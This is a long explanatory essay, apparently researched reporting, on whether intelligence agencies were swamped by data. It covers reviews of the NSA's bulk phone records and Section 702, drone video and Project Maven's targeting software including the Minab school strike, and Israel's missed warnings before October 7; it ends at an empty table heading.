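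The companies sent new records every day, and the NSA generally kept them for five years. No one looked at the vast majority of them. An analyst had to start each search from a phone number, called a seed, and one of 22 NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number had links to terrorism. For example, if one report said that a man had emailed a terrorism suspect to help with a plot, and another gave his phone number, that number qualified.

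The software then listed every number that had been in contact with the seed. The analyst could then look up the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts, for three "hops" in all. The second and third hops could reveal links that one person's records would not show. Suppose a suspect sometimes phones an unremarkable number. The FBI might never request that number's records, but if those records include calls to a second suspect, the number's owner may be a go-between.

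The results grow quickly with each hop. If every phone has 75 new contacts, one seed leads to 75 numbers, then 5,625, then about 420,000. In 2012 the court let the NSA run the searches automatically and put the results in a separate store, which analysts could search without showing the same suspicion again. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds that year, and the Board estimated that at that rate the store would hold records involving more than 120 million phone numbers.

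Very few of these reached the FBI. NSA analysts picked out numbers that seemed to matter and sent them to the bureau and other agencies, which had to find out who used each phone and whether there was anything to investigate. Between May 2006 and May 2009 the NSA sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers, or fewer than twenty numbers a week.

### What became of the tips

Five inspectors general reviewed the whole President's Surveillance Program in 2009. They published a short summary, and the government released much of the classified report in 2015 after The New York Times sued for it. The report describes an FBI study of a sample of tips from 2001 to 2004. The study found that 1.2 percent of the tips made a significant contribution, which the bureau defined as helping to identify a terrorist, deport a terrorism suspect or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. The FBI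 later checked the leads it had received from the program's warrantless wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none were significant.

A rate of about one in 80 may be acceptable if tips take little work to check and a good one might stop a mass killing. But the FBI credited a tip even if agents would have found the same person another way. The national security blog emptywheel quotes a passage in which CIA officials told the inspectors general that they used the program's reporting together with other intelligence, so they could seldom credit a success to the program alone.

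The President's Review Group, which President Obama appointed in 2013, concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could readily have obtained the same information in time with orders for particular numbers. Its five members included Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* described the group as finding the collection almost entirely useless, which is a stronger claim. Morell, by contrast, wrote in The Washington Post that the program would probably have prevented the September 11 attacks if it had existed in time, and that the government should keep it in a modified form.

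### Twelve success stories

The Board made the most detailed study. After the leak, intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which either the phone records or a separate program, Section 702, had "contributed to a success story." Twelve involved the phone records. The Board reviewed the classified files on all twelve to determine what the records had added and whether a narrower request could have produced the same result. It sorted the cases by how the records had helped, and some cases fit more than one category.

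| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Helped investigators rank leads quickly in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
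| Contributed directly to stopping an attack | 0 |

The Board wrote in January 2014 that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In nearly every case where the records added details, the FBI had obtained the same information by other means.

Officials often cited the September 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway in defense of the bulk phone records program. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked him how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York. He gave up the plan after the FBI inadvertently let him find out that it was watching him. The phone records produced a number for one of his accomplices,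 but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

The one arguable discovery was Basaaly Moalin, whose San Diego phone was indirectly linked to a number in Somalia that the NSA was tracking. The FBI had investigated him years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 he and three other men were found guilty of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The Board thought the FBI might well have noticed his number anyway, since it had already come up in other open investigations.

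Defenders of the program also argued that it would have shown that the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar was phoning a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board replied that the government already knew the safe house's number and could have asked American phone companies for records of any calls to or from it. It thought the main failure was that the CIA and FBI did not share information with each other. The Board seems right that finding al-Mihdhar did not require everyone's records, though someone would still have had to think of requesting the relevant ones.

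### The two dissents

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, two of the Board's five members, did not join its recommendation to end the program. Both thought the government's reading of Section 215 was reasonable, while the majority thought the law did not authorize the program. They also thought the majority had measured the program's value too narrowly. Brand argued that a preventive tool should be judged over the long term, not only by whether it has already been the key to stopping an attack, and that immediate access to the records could be critical after a large attack. Cook gave more weight to the records' use in sorting leads, confirming connections and ruling out an American link.

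The majority compared this argument to the case for fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. They answered that the program had given no advance notice of three attempted attacks, including Zazi's plot and the bombing of Flight 253. Flight 253 is a weak test of the program, because Abdulmutallab had been living abroad and a database of American phone calls was unlikely to include his.

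Seven years is also a short time to judge insurance against rare events. A program with a one-in-ten chance of stopping an attack each year would still have nearly an even chance of stopping none in seven years. The majority has better evidence about the program's smaller contributions. If the FBI could almost always get the same details by asking a phone company, the program helps only when such a request would be too slow, too limited in its reach or too late to recover old records. The Board saw little sign of this in the twelve cases, which the agencies themselves had chosen to show the program at its best.

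The Board recommended ending the program partly because of its harm to privacy, speech and association. Medine told Congress that the program's modest contribution did not outweigh that harm. Someone who cared less about the harm could accept all of the Board's findings on the twelve cases and still want to keep the records.

### The successor program

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA obtained those within two hops of an approved number. The agency still received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a 2020 study by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million different phone numbers.

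The program produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. One led the bureau to look into a person and decide that no further action was needed, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. PCLOB members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc put the cost at over $100 million in three years, or nearly $7 million per report. The NSA also kept receiving data with errors, and suspended the program in early 2019.

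Two other PCLOB members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, drew a narrower lesson. They agreed that the FBI had found the reports largely redundant, but blamed this partly on changes in technology since the original program. They still thought that tracing contacts over several hops could be valuable in general. Adam Klein, the PCLOB chairman, agreed with them because terrorist groups rely heavily on digital communications. The program's record is therefore weak evidence against contact analysis in general, though it shows that a narrower legal standard did not make the phone records much more useful.

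### Collection that reviewers found valuable

In July 2014, the same five Board members who had reviewed the phone records judged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more favorably. Section 702 lets agencies collect the calls and emails of chosen foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each person. The collection is targeted, although it had about 89,000 targets in 2013. The Board reported that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information collected under Section 702.

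The Board also found about 30 cases in which Section 702 first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 in which it helped an existing investigation. The emails that led to Zazi came from this program. Most of the cases concerned plots and suspects abroad. The Board looked for the same kinds of value in both programs, so a general dislike of surveillance is unlikely to explain its verdict on the phone records. But agencies supplied the examples for both programs, presumably choosing their best, so the successes are weaker evidence for Section 702 than the poor examples are against the phone records program.

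Bulk collection has also had a favorable review. In 2016 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, examined four bulk powers that the government wanted to put in a new law: intercepting communications, acquiring records such as phone data, holding large sets of personal data, and hacking equipment on a large scale. Anderson and three colleagues with security clearance studied about 60 cases, questioned intelligence staff and read internal documents. He found a proven operational case for the first three powers and a distinct but unproven one for bulk hacking. He thought that other methods, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive.

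Anderson's findings contradict the American ones less directly than they may seem to. He reviewed a much wider set of data, some of which included the content of messages, and he examined whether the powers met a real operational need that other methods could not meet equally well. He was not asked whether they were worth the intrusion. His work does rule out the conclusion that bulk collection never helps.

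Intelligence officials asked the National Research Council whether software could let them collect only targeted data and still learn as much. In a 2015 study, the council's committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection when a new suspect appears and analysts want to know whom he talked to before anyone suspected him. Targeted collection begins only after someone chooses a target, so analysts can't search earlier records unless someone else kept them. Federal rules required American phone companies to keep theirs for at least 18 months, which may be one reason the NSA's copy added so little. The committee did not judge whether the extra history justified bulk collection.

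### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it has continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorizations remain valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court reportedly approved the latest one in March for a year. Once they expire, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiration date as March 17, 2027.

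The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms. He and other privacy advocates have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

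Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, almost four times as many as in 2013. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily brief relies on information from Section 702. This shows that the brief's writers use the program heavily, but not how often the president learned something that no other source could have provided, which is closer to what the Board tried to establish in 2014. In 2023 a later Board again found the program valuable, but split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans.

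### What NSA staff wrote

Before the public knew about the phone records, some people inside the NSA worried that the agency had too much data. In 2015 The Intercept published about a dozen internal documents from Snowden's collection, many of them columns by intelligence analysts on the agency's network. The documents discuss the NSA's data collection in general and do not mention the Patriot Act.

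In "Do We Need a Bigger SIGINT Truck?" (SIGINT is short for signals intelligence), an analyst told a story about two people who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for the same price, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. The analyst had spent a day trying to find out which collections of phone data mattered most, in case the NSA ran out of storage, and had nearly given up. Nobody had measured their value, and a running joke at the agency was that shutting a collection off to see "if someone screams" was the only way to find out.

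Other staff wrote about the difficulty of choosing. One warned in 2011 of "analysis paralysis", when analysts struggle to pick the best of endless possibilities. Another complained in 2010 that analysts were drowning in information, but also asked whether anyone knew how many software tools the agency had, or how to find out if a colleague was already working on the same problem. Having less data would not have answered either question. A third doubted that more computing power would help, because in the past it had often given people more to deal with.

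According to a slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but 300 leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use." The larger set has ten times as many good leads, but an analyst who can check only three of the 300 and cannot tell which are good will usually find none.

In some of the documents, other NSA staff acknowledge the overload but maintain that the agency was adjusting well. The agency's 2013 budget request included $48.6 million for projects on "Coping with Information Overload." Keith Alexander, its director at the time, defended broad collection by saying, "You need the haystack to find the needle."

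### Whether the records made analysts miss other things

The reviews give good evidence that the American phone records yielded little. They do not establish the claim by Snowden and other critics that collecting so much causes analysts to overlook real threats. The inspectors general, the Review Group and the Board mostly examined what came of the program's results. To test the critics' claim, a reviewer would have to start with threats that analysts missed and find out whether the program had taken up the time they needed.

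The size of the database is a poor guide to whether the program overloaded analysts or investigators, because a record that no analyst opens costs money to store but takes up nobody's attention. Later in the program, the NSA sent out fewer than two reports a week based on these records, which is very unlikely to have overwhelmed the FBI.

The early years may have been different. In January 2006 The New York Times reported that after September 11 the NSA sent the FBI thousands of tips a month, that hundreds of agents had to check them, and that nearly all led to dead ends or innocent people. Officials told the newspaper that the bureau had complained of being swamped. This is the best evidence that the surveillance program hindered the FBI's work, since some of those agents could presumably have been doing something more productive. However, the officials did not identify a plot that agents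 missed because they were checking tips.

In 2015, Snowden noted that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had already been under surveillance. He argued that agencies were watching so many people that they did not understand what they had collected. The attacks show that collecting information on a man is not enough to stop him. But the FBI had also known about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, and the main problem there was that an agent decided to treat the case as closed. One cannot tell whether the volume of data, bad judgment or a lack of grounds for an arrest was to blame for the other attacks without knowing who had read what about the attackers.

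The NSA columns are better evidence of strain because the analysts who wrote them were describing their own work. Their weakness is that analysts cannot easily know what they have failed to notice. The strain also occurs in targeted collection, since the two men in San Diego who lost track of Nidal Hasan's messages were reading the communications of a single target. When the NSA suspended the successor program in 2019, it could have checked whether the analysts who had worked on those records found more elsewhere. The Board's study the next year covered the program's costs, errors and results but did not make that comparison.

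## Drone video and Project Maven

After 2001 the US military used more and more drones to follow people and vehicles in Afghanistan and Iraq. The drones sent back continuous footage, called full-motion video. Analysts can store this video for later study, but unlike stored phone records, it often needs someone to watch it live because troops on the ground may depend on what it shows.

### Hours of video and people to watch it

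"Military Is Awash in Data From Drones" (*New York Times*, 2010) reported that Air Force drones collected about 24 years' worth of video (roughly 210,000 hours) over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, co-written by the head of US Special Operations Command, estimates 327,000 hours for all military drones in 2011 and about 700,000 hours for 2017. The 2017 figure covers only Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, so the estimates show the growth only roughly.

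Watching one aircraft's feed takes several people. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a team assigned to a single Predator drone in February 2010, in which a coordinator supervised two screeners, the analysts who reported what the video showed. Filling just those three positions day and night takes about a dozen people if each works 42 hours a week. By about 2011, more than 50 Predators and Reapers were in the air at once, according to Popular Science's *Can Technology Save the Military From a Data Deluge?* The Air Force was adding 2,500 analysts in 2010, according to Infowarrior's *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*.

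For a while the Air Force seems to have kept up. In January 2010 its analysts were watching every second of its drone footage live. A year later, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that they were reviewing 1,000 hours of video a day. That would come to 365,000 hours a year, slightly more than the estimate of what all drones collected in 2011. But analysts could not always pay close attention to the feeds on their screens. One lieutenant in Virginia monitored ten screens for twelve hours a day while following as many as 30 text chats, talking on the phone and listening to a spy plane's pilot.

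By 2016 no one was watching much of the video. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad that year, he saw footage from small tactical drones, asked who was analyzing it, and was told that no one was. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could examine only a fraction of one drone's sensor data. Most of the data disappeared without anyone looking at it, although thousands of people worked on drone video and the Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on the drones and sensors.

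No exact figure is public for the share of video that went unwatched. The accounts from 2010 and 2017 also cover somewhat different video. The earlier ones concern the Air Force's live feeds, while the later ones include footage from small drones that ground units flew. The drones had changed too. The Air Force planned to fit Reapers with equipment that recorded in 10 directions at once and eventually as many as 65, so a screener watching one view would miss the others.

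### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. They killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). U.S. special forces and Afghan troops were in the nearby village of Khod, and their commander believed the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack them. A Predator drone had been following the vehicles since before dawn.

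The drone's crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and the screeners were at Hurlburt Field in Florida. The screeners watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window. The pilot then decided what to radio to an air controller working with the ground commander. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the exchange from the Army's investigation file.

| Time | What the screeners wrote | What the drone's crew did |
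|---|---|---|
| 5:34 a.m. | A man in the back of the pickup may have a weapon | The pilot radioed this immediately as a "possible rifle" |
| 5:36 | At least one child is near the SUV | The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, did not believe it |
| 5:37 | The child is helping the men load the SUV | The pilot said that helping them made the child guilty |
| 5:38 | Two children are at the SUV | The pilot radioed that there were "two possible children" |
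| 5:40 | A man has helped a child into the back of the SUV | A minute later, the pilot reported the possible use of human shields after seeing a scuffle in the pickup |

The screeners had not written "possible" about the children. The pilot told investigators that he added the word whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's call. When the screeners later identified an adolescent, the sensor operator said that teenagers can fight. The passengers stopped to pray at dawn, and the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

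The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the Army found the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The radio exchange complicates this slightly, because the air controller did hear about the children and acknowledged the message. But he heard a weaker version of it, along with reports of a rifle and human shields. Intercepted communications also described insurgents massing for an attack.

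Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed the crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting," as quoted in CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. He found they had ignored or played down anything suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyze the situation for the ground commander. At the post in Kandahar, a captain with three weeks in the job and little training was in charge overnight while three more senior officers slept. The captain watched some of the video and acknowledged messages but did not wake anyone. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

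In January 2011, Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel that information overload was an underlying cause of the crew's mistake. The crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and had not focused enough on the reports of children. An unnamed senior officer said the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

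The Predator crew's response to the messages about children looks more like the result of a fixed assumption than of overload. Doing several things at once can make people miss what is in front of them. In Army tests, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them. But the Predator crew read the messages aloud as they arrived and argued about them, and the pilot passed on a version within two minutes. He also complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew accepted weak evidence of a weapon but wanted much stronger evidence of a child.

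The screeners also had extra help that night, because their supervisor had doubled the number of people in every position to keep track of so many vehicles and passengers. The ground commander waited several hours before the attack, which left time to settle whether children were present. Fewer messages might have calmed the crew, but they would probably still have doubted the reports of children. The officials may be right about the strain on the crew, but their explanation accounts for less than McHale's does.

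### Teaching software to find objects

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wrote a memo creating a team to automate the processing of drone video for the war against ISIS. The team, which started with six members, became known as Project Maven. Work wanted it to provide "computer vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts." Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

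Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional mistakes would not be disastrous. Video seemed to qualify because much of the analysts' work was watching a screen, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide.

To build the detector, people first labeled objects in more than 150,000 images by hand, assigning each object to a class such as vehicle, person or building. The developers used these images to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find similar objects in new footage. They hoped to have a million images by the end of January 2018, because the same truck looks different from another height or angle. The first version covered only a limited number of classes, and Shanahan planned to add more later.

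The software drew a box around each object it detected and displayed a label with a confidence score. Shanahan told the journal OTH in November 2017 that analysts also needed each object's position on a map, a feature the team was then testing. The boxes automated part of the processing and could save analysts some searching and counting. The analysis was still left to people, who had to decide whether a label such as "person" was right, what the person was doing, and whether anyone needed to know.

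Maven's first algorithms went into use in December 2017. Allen wrote that month that users strongly praised them, and he called the project's success "frankly incredible." The Modern War Institute essay, which appeared after users had more experience with the software, reports that special operations troops initially saw potential in it but complained of many false detections. Its accuracy at the start was only around 50 percent, and it had trouble telling men, women and children apart, which is what the Uruzgan crew most needed to do.

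Later figures were somewhat better. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it fell below 30 percent. A Ukrainian drone developer told the newspaper that camouflage is a problem for similar systems and that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets.

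A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed objects. If the software boxes every truck and an equal number of rocks, half the boxes are wrong, but a person can dismiss the rocks quickly and no truck is lost. Missing half the trucks is much more serious when nobody watches the rest of the footage, even if the software boxes no rocks. The published figures do not separate these errors, so they do not show how much video it was safe to leave unwatched.

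### A system that proposes targets

The Maven team soon found that its data was scattered across unconnected storage systems. Its engineers mailed hard drives to units in the field, asked them to copy their best footage, and at times had fifty or more drives in circulation. Better detectors would not help much if analysts still had to collect everything else by hand, so the project expanded to combine data from many sources.

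Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir, which builds software for combining data, became the main contractor. In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted communications, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Users see the data together on one map.

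The Maven Smart System marks possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The system can also suggest targets and rank them by priority, and it now uses language models to summarize documents and look for patterns.

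The system has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract was meant to give thousands of people at five combatant commands access to it, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a formal place in the defense budget.

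Maven's uses now go well beyond watching video. By September 2026, the Pentagon was also using it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Expanded licensing for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard included the system in a modernization plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

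### More analysis or more targets

Shanahan wanted Maven to give analysts time "to think, to red team, and to consider contrarian views." Red teaming means arguing the enemy's side or attacking one's own conclusions. He did not expect Maven to reduce the number of analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, later estimated that people had spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analyzing it.

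Officials mostly publicize results about speed and numbers of targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

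CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or judgment, but its evidence is about productivity. Twenty people working for 24 hours without a break would have had less than half an hour to check each of 1,000 targets. This is only an illustration, since planners had chosen many of the Iranian targets long before the war and could have checked them earlier. But it shows how quickly adding targets can use up the time saved by working faster. On the public evidence, much of the gain in Iran went into striking more targets, with little sign that analysts examined each one more deeply.

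One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times afterward without correcting the entry.

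Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who compiled the target list. Albergotti argues AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the new technology was probably not at fault.

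Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that it had identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as factors, along with outdated intelligence and the wrong classification, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. By late October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

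These accounts may be compatible. The uncorrected entry explains why the database listed a school as a military site, and the pace may help explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. Officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. These additions left reviewers with much more to check. But extra time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to check sources outside the database or to compare new satellite images with old ones.

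Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is closer to what Shanahan had in mind in 2017, provided the checks can delay a strike when they raise doubts.

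## The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, began firing rockets at Israel, and about 5,000 attackers broke through the border barrier. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack years earlier. Officers had translated it, read it and named it Jericho Wall, so unread data can explain only part of this failure. The main rival explanations are that officials had a fixed belief about Hamas and that Hamas deceived them.

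Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate collects intelligence and writes assessments for the government. Its Unit 8200 intercepts communications. The Gaza Division, which guarded the border under the army's Southern Command, had its own intelligence officer. The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, ran informants in Gaza.

### The plan

Yahya Sinwar, who became Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017, was the plan's main author, according to DW. The plan called for a surprise attack on the Gaza Division and for taking hostages. In its published findings, summarized in WFIU and WTIU's *What went wrong?*, the Shin Bet acknowledges that Israel obtained one version in 2018 and another in 2022. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, note that the plan included details of Israeli positions and communications hubs near the border. The Gaza Division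 thought the plan was aspirational and beyond Hamas's abilities, according to Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*.

At least one general took the plan more seriously. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes a General Staff meeting in July 2022 at which Yaron Finkelman, then head of the operations division, ordered preparations for a war along the lines of Jericho Wall. Nobody carried out the order. Finkelman also concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised the attack as an exercise or if Israel wrongly attributed Hamas's readiness to fear of an Israeli strike. By October 2023 he commanded the southern front, and at 3 a.m. on the day of the attack he reportedly misread Hamas's activity in both ways.

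Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff in 2023, had earlier led Military Intelligence and Southern Command, but he first heard of the Jericho Wall plan two weeks after the war began. According to All Israel News, a later panel found that nobody had tracked the plan continuously and systematically from August 2022 until the attack, and called this gap a "black hole." Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that political leaders knew of the plan.

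### The sergeant's warnings

A sergeant in Unit 8200, whom most reports call V., compared the plan with what Hamas was practicing. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email she sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. She wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that Hamas already had forces that had practiced it and could carry it out when ordered. She added, borrowing from the Book of Ezekiel, that the sword was coming and that it was time to warn the nation.

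A lieutenant colonel had answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* attributes a similar reply to the division's intelligence officer. When she contacted the division again in late September, he told her a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after the festival of Sukkot, which was ending when Hamas attacked.

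Young women conscripts who watched the border cameras also reported Hamas fighters training to destroy border posts and attack mock tanks. Officers in Military Intelligence replied that the training kept up the fighters' skills and morale, and Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed the reports as alarmist. Jones and Pinfold think contempt for junior women may have played a part, but caution against giving this too much weight, since officers had also dismissed the plan itself.

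In the weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 wrote a report called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training," which said Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Accounts conflict about what happened to the report. In *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024), junior members of the unit say they flagged it to senior officers, who ignored them. Military sources say the unit did not send it to the highest-ranking officials. They also say a junior officer in the Gaza Division found it on October 1 and saw its importance, but discussed it only with other junior people.

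V. had matched Hamas's plan to its training and told the officer responsible for the area, whereas nobody had put together the clues about the hijackers before September 11. Hanauer and Connell therefore blame the surprise chiefly on leaders who refused to see connections that analysts had already made. However, V. did not give a date, so an officer could have believed her about Hamas's abilities and still doubted that it would attack that week.

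### The night of October 6

At least five warning signs reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command during the night. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes them, using details that the military censor cleared in November 2026. Dozens of SIM cards came on across Gaza, rocket units made unusual movements, and anti-tank forces changed their deployment. Senior Hamas officials acted suspiciously, and Mohammed Deif, the group's military chief, entered a tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

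Officials found an explanation for each sign. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, they mostly argued that similar things had happened in earlier weeks, months and years. They also thought Hamas was nervous because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel might assassinate the group's leaders. That would explain why Deif had taken shelter.

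The Shin Bet counted 45 SIM cards that became active gradually between the evening of October 5 and two hours before the attack. Its agents dismissed them because about as many had become active at the same time the previous year. The Office of Naval Intelligence reasoned in much the same way in 1941 when Japanese carriers went silent, because silent carriers had twice before turned out to be near home.

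Eyal and Ben Kimon stress that officials judged the signs separately. The five signs together should have raised more alarm than any one of them. If each appeared on one ordinary night in ten, independently of the others, all five would appear together about once in 100,000 ordinary nights. This figure exaggerates the rarity, because leaders who feared assassination might well hide, move their launchers and switch on spare phones at the same time.

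The Shin Bet reported at 1:00 a.m. that Hamas was making emergency preparations, but judged that the group did not want an escalation. At 3:03 the Shin Bet told the other security services and the prime minister's National Security Council that the phones and other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity." At 4:30 its chief, Ronen Bar, briefed his deputies, and a team went south in case of an infiltration.

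Halevi and Finkelman discussed the situation overnight and decided not to raise the alert for the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died the next day. Southern Command planned to respond with more aerial surveillance in the morning. Officers didn't tell the troops about the signs because Hamas watched Israeli movements and might have worked out how Israel was spying on it. The head of the air force received no briefing, and other senior officers received only part of the information.

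The military's investigators thought that the troops could have been better prepared without exposing any source, and that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. They also found that the abundance of information had blurred the line between the units that gathered intelligence and the teams that analyzed it, and that intelligence centers had come to pass material along more than they examined it.

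### What the inquiries found

The military and the Shin Bet investigated themselves and published summaries in February and March 2025. Eyal Zamir, who replaced Halevi, then had a panel of former senior officers, led by retired general Sami Turgeman, check the military's work. The panel found only 10 of the 25 investigations it reviewed fully sound, according to The JC. None had covered the handling of Jericho Wall, so in November 2025 Zamir appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to study it (Fabian, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*). Zamir gave Numa's panel two months, but it was still working in July 2026, according to Arutz Sheva's *This Is How the Intelligence Failure Was Born* (2026).

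| Inquiry | Main findings on intelligence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
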